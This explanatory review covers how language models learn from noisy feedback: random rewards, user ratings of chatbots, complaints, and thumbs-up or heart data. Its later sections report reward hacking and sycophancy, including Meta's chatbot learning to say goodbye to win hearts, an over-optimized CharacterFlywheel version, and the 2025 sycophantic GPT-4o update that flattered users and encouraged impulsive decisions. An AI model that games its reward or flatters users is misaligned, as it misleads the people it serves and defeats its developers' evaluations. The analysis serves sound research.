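Random rewards push equally hard in every direction on average, but Shao and colleagues suggest that they favour code because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a word with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but the upper limit of 1.08 has no effect because no probability exceeds 1. The probability of a likely word can therefore rise more freely than it can fall. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved steadily, but rose in some runs and fell in others.

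According to Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects this explanation. The 2025 paper argues instead that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model, which has fewer wrong answers to reinforce by accident.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the gains in Qwen 2.5 to parts of the network that retrieve memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random ones produced small, unstable gains at best. Shao and colleagues also found a clear advantage for correct rewards on a competition held after the models' training data ended.

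The starting score is also questionable. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that Shao and colleagues raised its accuracy considerably with meaningless placeholder text. Part of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from compensating for a poor prompt.

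### One lucky run

Memorization can't explain everything, because Mao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same fixed log of answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this sixteen times.

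The later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to as high as 80% with answers written by the earlier version. The earlier version never got above 9.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends both on what the model can already do and on which answers happen to be rewarded.

But the later version gained only 4.5 points on average across sixteen runs, and most of that came from a single run that gained 66.5 points. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. When the log came from the later version itself, the average gain rose to 13.7 points.

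These results show that a single control run can be very misleading. A researcher who tried random rewards once would probably have found no effect, but could by luck have found an enormous one. The result for eBay's shuffled stars has no error bars, although a lucky or unlucky run is less of a concern there because the real stars produced no gain.

It also matters whether the feedback in a control is really uninformative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, mentions a set of supposedly wrong answers of which 16.4% were right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on completely wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the right format. It also reports that training on noisy labels left accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on clean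 ones.

As with eBay's product titles, examples can help a model while the scores on them hardly matter, even when the model's parameters don't change. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) put a model's earlier attempts at a task into its prompt, together with their rewards, and let it try again. The earlier attempts improved the model's results by largely the same amount whether the rewards were true, reversed, random or missing.

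Random rewards can also confirm that feedback works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy from about 5% to 76%. When the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, the model still reached 72%. When they reversed them for half the questions, the rewards no longer favoured correct answers and the model learned nothing. Nearly all of the improvement with 40% reversed must therefore have come from the small majority of correct rewards.

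A model can learn from very noisy feedback if the feedback is right slightly more often than wrong and there is enough of it. eBay's star ratings failed, and since the correlation between customers' and experts' ratings was about zero, collecting more stars would probably not have helped.

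## What can dialogue systems learn from their users' reactions?

Dialogue systems can learn from their users' ratings even though single ratings are unreliable, because much of the error averages out across similar conversations. Users also react in words, and a complaint such as "You forgot to import json" contains far more information than a star rating. Complaints help a model fix the reply they refer to, but it's less clear that training on them improves its answers to other users.

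### Why conversations are hard to rate

A remark such as "I saw a great film last night" has many good replies, and people differ about which they like. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues therefore expected noise to be an even bigger problem in dialogue than in translation.

Chatbot ratings also often cover a whole conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that some faults, such as repetition and contradiction, appear only over several turns. But a single rating at the end doesn't show which reply was at fault, which makes the credit assignment problem worse. People may not weigh the replies equally either. According to psychological research Smith and colleagues cite, the beginning and end of a series affect overall judgment more than the middle.

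It's also harder to measure how reliable the ratings are, because each conversation has only one user, whereas several people can rate the same translation. Other people can rate the transcript, but they may find it harder to judge a conversation they didn't take part in. Many users never rate at all, because they don't want to prolong a conversation after they've got what they needed.

### Did the caller get what they wanted?

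Users of a dialogue system built for a specific task can be asked whether it gave them what they needed, which is a simpler question than how good the conversation was. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to call it with a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address. Afterwards the callers answered yes or no to "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

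The researchers had set the tasks, so they could check whether each caller had completed theirs. One caller forgot to ask for the address but still reported success. An older training method used only conversations in which the caller's answer matched the check. It took about 700 conversations to collect 500 of these, so the answer and the check disagreed about 29% of the time. Some of these disagreements weren't the callers' fault, because callers also failed the check if they departed from the task but were happy with the result. Each conversation had only one rater, so we can't tell how often different people would agree.

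Su and colleagues trained a reward model on the callers' answers while the service was running. The model predicted whether a caller would report success, based on how similar conversations had gone, and allowed for random errors in the answers. After the first 50 conversations, the service asked for feedback only if the predicted chance of success was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it learned from the prediction. The service earned 20 points for each success and lost one point for each turn, to keep conversations short.

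Between the 500th and 850th conversations, callers reported success 90.9% of the time with the service that used a reward model, compared with 87.1% for one that learned directly from every answer, a statistically significant difference. Across three training runs, the first service requested feedback after only 454 of 2,550 conversations. In the other conversations, the reward model detected just 52% of the failures that callers reported, but it almost never classified a success as a failure.

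These results suggest that a reward model can reduce both the noise in users' answers and how often a system has to ask for them. However, the researchers compared the services by asking callers whether they had everything they wanted, the same yes-or-no question they considered unreliable. The service with more yes answers may therefore not have given more callers what they wanted.

### Five stars for a bad conversation

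Ratings are harder to interpret when a conversation has no purpose beyond enjoyment. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, which won the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots that talk through Amazon's Alexa. At the end, customers rated how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again, from 1 to 5.

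Customers gave 44% of the conversations five stars and 11% one star. Some of the high ratings look wrong. In one five-star conversation, the chatbot repeatedly failed to understand that the user was talking about Harry Potter, and the user ended with "stop i gotta go". An expert read 50 randomly chosen five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer.

Two researchers also compared about 400 pairs of conversations and judged which would make a user more likely to come back. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.83, was far higher than that of translation raters, but both were trained researchers, and one had worked in an Alexa Prize team for more than a year. They could also answer "cannot tell", and Liang and colleagues discarded those pairs.

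The researchers disagreed with the customers' ratings on about a third of the pairs, and how often they disagreed depended heavily on the gap in stars.

| Gap between the two customers' ratings | Pairs on which the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

Random ratings would produce 50% in every row. The higher-rated conversation is therefore barely more likely to be the better one when the gap is one star, but it usually is when the gap is four stars. Unlike eBay's stars, these ratings contain some information about what the experts were judging. The customers may also have been right in some of their disagreements with the experts, since they knew best whether they wanted to talk to the chatbot again.

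### Cleaning up the stars

Liang and colleagues then trained models on the customers' ratings. They tested the models on 203 of the pairs that the experts had compared, to see whether the models could pick the conversation the experts preferred.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting the number of stars | 64.0% |
| Predicting which conversation got more stars | 73.0% |
| The same, with the other 200 expert comparisons added | 74.9% |
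| First two cleaning steps | 83.7% |
| All three cleaning steps | 89.2% |

In the first cleaning step, the model learned what a coherent conversation looks like without using any ratings, by distinguishing real conversations from copies with one line replaced by a random one. The second step replaced each rating with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations. In the third, the researchers removed the ratings that worsened predictions of the other 200 expert comparisons. They identified these ratings with Shapley values, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy.

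The model reached 83.7% after the first two steps, without training on any expert judgments, although the customers' ratings matched the experts on only about two-thirds of pairs. Averaging over similar conversations apparently cancelled much of the random error. This supports the idea that many outputs with one rating each can be enough to train a reward model, even if the individual ratings are poor.

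Unlike the first two steps, the third uses the experts to decide which customers to believe. This makes the model better at predicting the experts' judgments, which may differ from the customers'. Liang and colleagues built the model to evaluate conversations and did not use it to train a chatbot. With only 203 test pairs, the best result has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

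### Reliable averages from unreliable ratings

Paid raters can give very consistent results when the question is only which chatbot is better. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) had about 250 Mechanical Turk workers talk to chatbots and rate each conversation immediately afterwards. The workers rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or kept repeating itself.

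Each worker had six conversations, one of them with a deliberately bad chatbot that gave random replies with some of the words scrambled. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate this chatbot significantly lower than the others. This check catches people who give everything a high score, whom a test with only good conversations would miss. It also doesn't penalize workers for unusual tastes. The researchers then standardized each worker's scores.

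Ji and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice and excluded 30% of the workers the first time and 44% the second. The ten chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs, even though workers chose their own topics.

Single ratings may still have been unreliable, because each average covered roughly 80 to 100 conversations. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of that many ratings can reach a reliability of 0.97 even if the reliability for each conversation is only about 0.25. Ji and colleagues note that their method relies on random errors cancelling out, not on consistent individual ratings. The chatbots also ranged from older recurrent networks to Transformers, and large differences between systems make a high correlation easier to achieve.

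The same contrast appears in Amazon's data. Ji and colleagues report that in the first Alexa Prize, the chatbots' average ratings from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93 with those from ordinary users, although the employees' ratings were about 20% lower. But Liang and colleagues cite Amazon's finding that individual users agreed very little with each other.

The best way to collect ratings depends on how the chatbots differ. Smith and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a bot for six turns each and compared five methods:

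- Workers judged each reply as it arrived, for example on whether it was interesting.
- Workers rated the finished conversation from 1 to 5.
- Workers chose between replies from two chatbots at every turn, and the conversation continued with the one they chose.
- Workers read conversations that two chatbots had had with people and chose the better chatbot.
- Workers did the same with conversations in which each chatbot had talked to itself.

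The best method depended on the kind of difference being detected. Choosing between replies worked well when one chatbot's replies fitted the conversation better than the other's. Comparing whole conversations worked better for differences that build up over several turns, such as the typical length of a reply. Judging one chatbot at a time worked well when the two were similar and differed slightly in quality, for example because one had more parameters.

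### Reactions that nobody asked for

A system can also learn from what users say during the conversation, without asking them for ratings. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports that in 2019 Hancock and colleagues let a chatbot extract new training examples from its own conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that in 2023 Pang and colleagues estimated users' satisfaction from signals such as the length of their replies. Length is ambiguous, because people may write a long message when they are interested or when they have to explain what went wrong.

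Users of today's language models often say what they think of a reply. Liu and colleagues looked for this in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from a website where people test and compare models, while WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversations. They used five types of feedback, which Shachar Don-Yehiya and two colleagues had proposed in 2024:

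- praise, such as "Great, thanks"
- a repeated or reworded request
- a complaint that includes the correction, such as "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday"
- a complaint without a correction, such as "That is incorrect"
- a request for clarification or more information

Two of the researchers independently labelled 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the exact type of feedback. This is good agreement on how to classify the users' reactions, but it doesn't show that the users' complaints were justified.

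Feedback was mostly negative and made up more than half of users' messages later in long conversations. The LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because the researchers used conversations in which the 2024 study had already found it. The WildChat sample was random but included only 34 conversations.

Praise was not always a good signal to learn from. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones, and in both collections they were slightly more toxic. The researchers read some of these conversations and found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. A system that reinforced every praised reply would learn to answer such requests more often.

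### Polite complaints and sarcasm

To collect feedback on a large scale, researchers need a program that recognizes it, and such programs make many mistakes. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the conversations they had fully labelled themselves, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. When a model fails to learn from such data, the cause may therefore be these mistakes as well as the users' reactions.

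Tone makes reactions harder to classify. Kongsilp had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write thousands of reactions of different kinds and then classify them as approval, disapproval or unclear. It never classified a firm rejection as approval, but it misclassified about half of its polite complaints and about half of its sarcastic remarks that way. Some of the reactions may have turned out less critical than they were meant to be. The experiment shows which reactions are easy to misread, but it can't show how often this happens in practice because real users didn't write them.

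Kongsilp also trained small models to interpret users' reactions and tested them on simulated shoppers. When shoppers politely complained or gave up, one version mistook this for success 15.8% of the time. The next version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict, which reduced these errors to 1.0%. But it recognized 59% of plain statements of acceptance, down from 70%. Kongsilp designed the new version after seeing the old one fail with the same simulated shoppers, so it might do worse with other users.

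### Does training on complaints help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests where users had complained about the original reply. In one version they gave it only the request, and in the other they also included the old reply and the complaint. As a control, they had it write new replies to randomly chosen requests.

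They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. They also tried KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. They used it to train the models toward replies that had received praise and away from those that had received complaints, much as a system could do with thumbs up and down.

The researchers used GPT-4 to score the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people for testing, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

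| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

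Mistral improved enormously, but mostly because it was imitating a better model. New replies to random requests were enough for that, just as a random subset of titles was enough in the eBay study. Choosing requests that had led to complaints made no consistent difference. (The paper's text says that this helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, but its table shows two.)

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the MT-Bench scores by about half a point but lowered the WildBench scores by 5 and 20 points. With complaints from LMSYS, the MT-Bench score rose by 0.15 points for Vicuna and did not rise for Mistral, while the WildBench scores fell by 4 and 8 points.

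Liu and colleagues concluded that users' feedback is a noisy training signal. They suggest that a model may learn from complaints to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which is a disadvantage on WildBench, where the instructions are mostly clear. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model in a separate test preferred replies written with access to the complaint over those written without it 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request.

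### Repairs that a judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the evaluation is at fault. They took replies to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a model write four faulty versions of each. Each version contained a different type of error, such as a missing essential step or a swapped cause and effect. This gave them 2,000 faulty replies, each with a simulated complaint.

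They also collected 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. Many complaints reflect what one person wants, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The researchers therefore used a model to select complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model selected 48% of them, and a human annotator who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86%.

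Two models then revised the faulty replies, with and without seeing the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Problems fixed | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, without the complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Planted errors, with the complaint | 96% | 81% |
| Real complaints, without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints, with the complaint | 89% | 53% |

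(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 43% and 78%, but its tables give the figures shown here.)

The gains were larger when the complaint explained more. When the complaint included the correction, the share of planted errors fixed rose by 9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 32 for Qwen3-8B. Complaints that named the problem without correcting it gave gains of about 6 and 17 points. Just saying "Wrong", which conveys about as much as a thumbs down, gave gains of about 3 and 10 points.

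Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of each reply without seeing the complaint. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised replies with planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the version written without the complaint 38% of the time and the version written with it 27% of the time; the rest were ties. When the complaints came from real users, it also picked the revisions written without the complaint more often, for both models.

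Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because a model often finds the error by itself and also improves other things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore limited the comparison to cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem. For planted errors, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. For real complaints, the rates were only 34% and 54%.

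When the planted error was the only difference between two replies, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think it misses errors when the replies also differ in style, since revisions written without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting. It may also be unable to recognize errors that similar models can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72% on those it could fix only with the complaint.

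### How strong is the case against the judge?

The planted errors are good evidence that complaints help, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each reply. The check of whether a revision had fixed the error also agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.81. For real complaints, the kappa was only 0.24, so the figures of 34% and 54% are much less certain. The check also measures whether a revision follows the complaint, which favours a model that has read it.

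Even for the planted errors, the judge may be more accurate than it appears. Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 1,700 of the 2,000 errors without help. If the check wrongly failed 4% of those revisions, about 65 of them would be among the 205 cases in which only the complaint seemed to help. Both revisions would then be correct in almost a third of those 205 cases, and the judge would have had no error to overlook there. There is also no human comparison of the revisions, because the annotators found the replies too long and technical.

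A biased judge could also have affected the results of Liu and colleagues, who relied on GPT-4 for their scores. But bias alone doesn't easily explain why the scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other, because GPT-4 used the same instructions for both. Another explanation is that Liu and colleagues didn't filter out personal wishes. A model that learns to answer requests for a pasta recipe with a vegan one will please the person who complained but disappoint most others. When about half of all complaints are of this kind, training on them could easily make a model worse at following instructions.

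The two studies are therefore compatible. Complaints help a model fix the reply they refer to, but they don't necessarily help it answer the next person's question better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model. Researchers could test this by training a model only on complaints that apply to everyone, then having people check its answers to new questions for specific errors.

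## What goes wrong when a chat assistant is trained on thumbs-up data?

A chat assistant trained on thumbs-up data learns to write replies that get a thumbs-up, which aren't always the best ones. Few users rate replies, and those who do tend to do it at certain moments, such as the end of a pleasant conversation. Training then exaggerates whatever the popular replies have in common, such as flattery or a warm goodbye. The ratings still contain useful information, and the damage depends largely on how strongly training optimizes for them.

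### From a click to a reward

Developers usually train on thumbs-up data by first training a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether a user will click thumbs-up. They train it on logged conversations, labelling a reply 1 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. If the classifier predicts a click with probability *p*, its loss is −log *p* when the user clicked and −log(1 − *p*) when they didn't. Developers can then use *p* as the assistant's reward, or use it to rank several candidate replies and keep the highest-scoring one.

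This probability combines two things:

$$P(\text{up} \mid \text{reply}) = P(\text{vote} \mid \text{reply}) \times P(\text{up} \mid \text{vote}, \text{reply})$$

The first factor is how likely the user is to vote at all, and the second is how likely that vote is to be positive. A reply can score well because people approve of it or because it comes at a moment when people tend to vote.

Such moments are rare and unevenly distributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar signal in Meta's AI chatbot, where users can press on a reply and add a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies got one. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often gave them to close a conversation. A reply without a heart counted as a 0 in the training data, whether the user disliked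 it or just read it and left.

### A 92% approval rate

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good. Users click thumbs-up on 5% of the good answers and thumbs-down on 1% of the bad ones, and they never click the wrong button. The log then contains 35 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 92%, although only 70% of the answers were good.

More careful users wouldn't fix this, because every vote is already correct. More data wouldn't fix it either, because a million answers would produce 35,000 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down, which is still 92% positive.

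A new version can change how often people vote as well as how good the answers are, so the gap can change too. A constant gap would matter less, since developers mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose the new version gives only 600 good answers but words its mistakes so pleasantly that users vote down just 0.5% of the bad ones. The log now has 30 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, so approval has risen to 94% even though the share of good answers has fallen to 60%.

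If developers knew the voting rates, they could correct the log with inverse propensity scoring, the method described earlier for logged translations. Dividing 35 by 0.05 gives 700 good answers, and dividing 3 by 0.01 gives 300 bad ones. But the rates depend on users' behavior and nobody records them, so developers would have to estimate them, for example by paying people to judge a random sample of answers that got no votes. The correction also wouldn't fix votes that some users cast in bad faith.

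### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Developers can also skip the classifier and train the assistant directly on the thumbs with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Liu and colleagues used for praise and complaints. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

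KTO starts by measuring how much more likely a reply has become since training began:

$$r_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training. The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> is an estimate of how far the assistant has drifted from that model overall. Each reply then has a value, which depends on its label:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x, y))\big) & \text{if the reply is bad} \end{cases}$$

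The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> are the weights of good and bad replies. The loss is the average of λ − *v*, so training makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the general drift.

The curve also makes KTO largely ignore votes that conflict strongly with the rest. A reply's influence on training is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which starts at 0.25 for every reply. Suppose a user gives a bad reply a thumbs-up by accident, and other votes push similar replies down until β(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>) is −4. σ(1 − σ) is then 0.018, so the mistaken vote has about a fourteenth of its initial influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage when feedback is noisy, but warn that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

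A further risk with thumbs data is that, if most clicks reward flattery, the votes that conflict with the rest are the ones that reward honesty. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when people disagree about two replies, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority's choice, which for thumbs data means the majority of those who clicked.

KTO can handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

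$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where *n<sub>D</sub>* and *n<sub>U</sub>* are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 35 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, each thumbs-down should count roughly 8 to 12 times as much as a thumbs-up. This stops the thumbs-up from dominating, but it also multiplies the effect of a mistaken thumbs-down.

In the researchers' experiments, KTO roughly matched or beat DPO, a popular method for training on pairs. They trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one reply per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's replies to those in the dataset 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model, each with a margin of error of about four points. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good replies.

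The labels in these experiments came from preference datasets, not from users' clicks, so the results are only suggestive for thumbs data. The researchers also discarded the good replies at random, whereas users choose which replies to vote on. The experiments therefore show that KTO copes with imbalance, but not that it copes with the kind of selection that turned 70% into 92%. KTO is also useful for other kinds of labels. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

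### Hearts for saying goodbye

Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million replies from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of which had received hearts, and used it as a reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers varied the weight of the classifier's score, kept the other two weights fixed, and tested each resulting model on at least a million prompts from real users.

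| Weight of the hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is statistically solid, but it amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer.

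The goodbyes show how the classifier went wrong. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, probably because people gave hearts at the end of conversations that had gone well. The assistant learned to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't over. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

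The classifier also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. The classifier was also poor at telling true statements from false ones.

### Why a small bias grows

Suppose the classifier's score for a reply is the reply's quality, plus a small bonus *b* if the reply contains a goodbye, plus random error. Collecting more votes reduces the random error but not the bonus, as with the shared biases described earlier.

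Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. To stop the assistant from changing too much, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If β is now the strength of this penalty and *s* is the score, the best the assistant can do is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x, y)/\beta}$$

If replies with and without a goodbye are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of a goodbye by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>. Suppose that 0.72% of replies contain one before training, as in Meta's test. If the penalty β equals the bonus *b*, the share rises to 1.9%. If developers weaken the penalty to a third of the bonus, the share rises to 13%, and at a fifth it reaches 52%, even though the bias in the scores is the same.

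Ranking a few candidates once has a more limited effect. If the assistant writes four replies and the classifier always picks one with a goodbye when it can, the share of chosen replies with a goodbye can rise only to 1 − (1 − 0.0072)<sup>4</sup>, or 2.8%. But if the assistant trains on the chosen replies before writing the next set, the share could reach 11% after the second round, 37% after the third and 84% after the fourth. Han and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of four replies over about 10,000 training steps, yet goodbyes reached only 2.8%, presumably because the other rewards and the drift penalty held them back.

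### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people used the product during a week-long test) and depth (how much they used it if they used it at all).

The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of replies. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict five things users might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, click thumbs-up, click thumbs-down or write a comment. They kept only the predictions for continuing the conversation and clicking thumbs-up, which were the most reliable. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the main reward model.

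Even so, Nie and colleagues found four biases that made the classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards. One was delay, because users often ignored a clarifying question and clicked thumbs-up on the concrete answer that followed. The thumbs classifier therefore preferred long answers to useful questions. Another was that users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.

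The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict clicks fairly well from the task alone. Finally, the classifiers relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

Biases from the task and earlier mood should do less harm when developers rank candidate replies to the same message, because all the candidates share the same task and history. These biases matter more if developers also discard every candidate below a fixed score, as in the procedure Nie and colleagues describe, because replies from popular tasks will pass more easily. The biases towards long answers and goodbyes remain after ranking because they favour one candidate over another.

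Version 12 was optimized too far. Version 11 had increased breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, but with version 12, breadth was almost unchanged and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12.

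Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning and try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, ideally at 60%. The next three versions increased engagement again. The limit is a rule of thumb based on a few releases, so it may not suit other products.

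The paper gives the failure of version 12 and the four biases as the reasons for using the classifiers only to help rank candidates, though it doesn't say that the thumbs classifier caused the failure. For each message, a model writes several replies, and the assistant later learns to imitate the highest-ranked one if its score is high enough. The ranking is based mainly on annotators' comparisons, but the predicted thumbs-up also contributes.

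As the calculation above shows, ranking limits how much a bias can grow in one round, but Meta repeats the process for every version. The researchers therefore also monitor whether the chosen replies are longer than the rejected ones or have more of other features, such as emojis and stock phrases.

Such habits can also come from sources other than the reward. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis before the reward model scored the replies, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

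### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving thumbs data was an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had introduced an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

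Besides adding this reward, the update changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's post describes no experiment that separates the effects. Still, Han and colleagues found something similar in a controlled test, where replies became less helpful when hearts were given more weight.

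The tests before the release failed to reveal the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it, all with good results. If users like being flattered, a model trained on their votes will do well in a test that counts their votes. The test of the restaurant service described earlier had the same weakness.

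Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the user tests look good.

### Learning whom to manipulate

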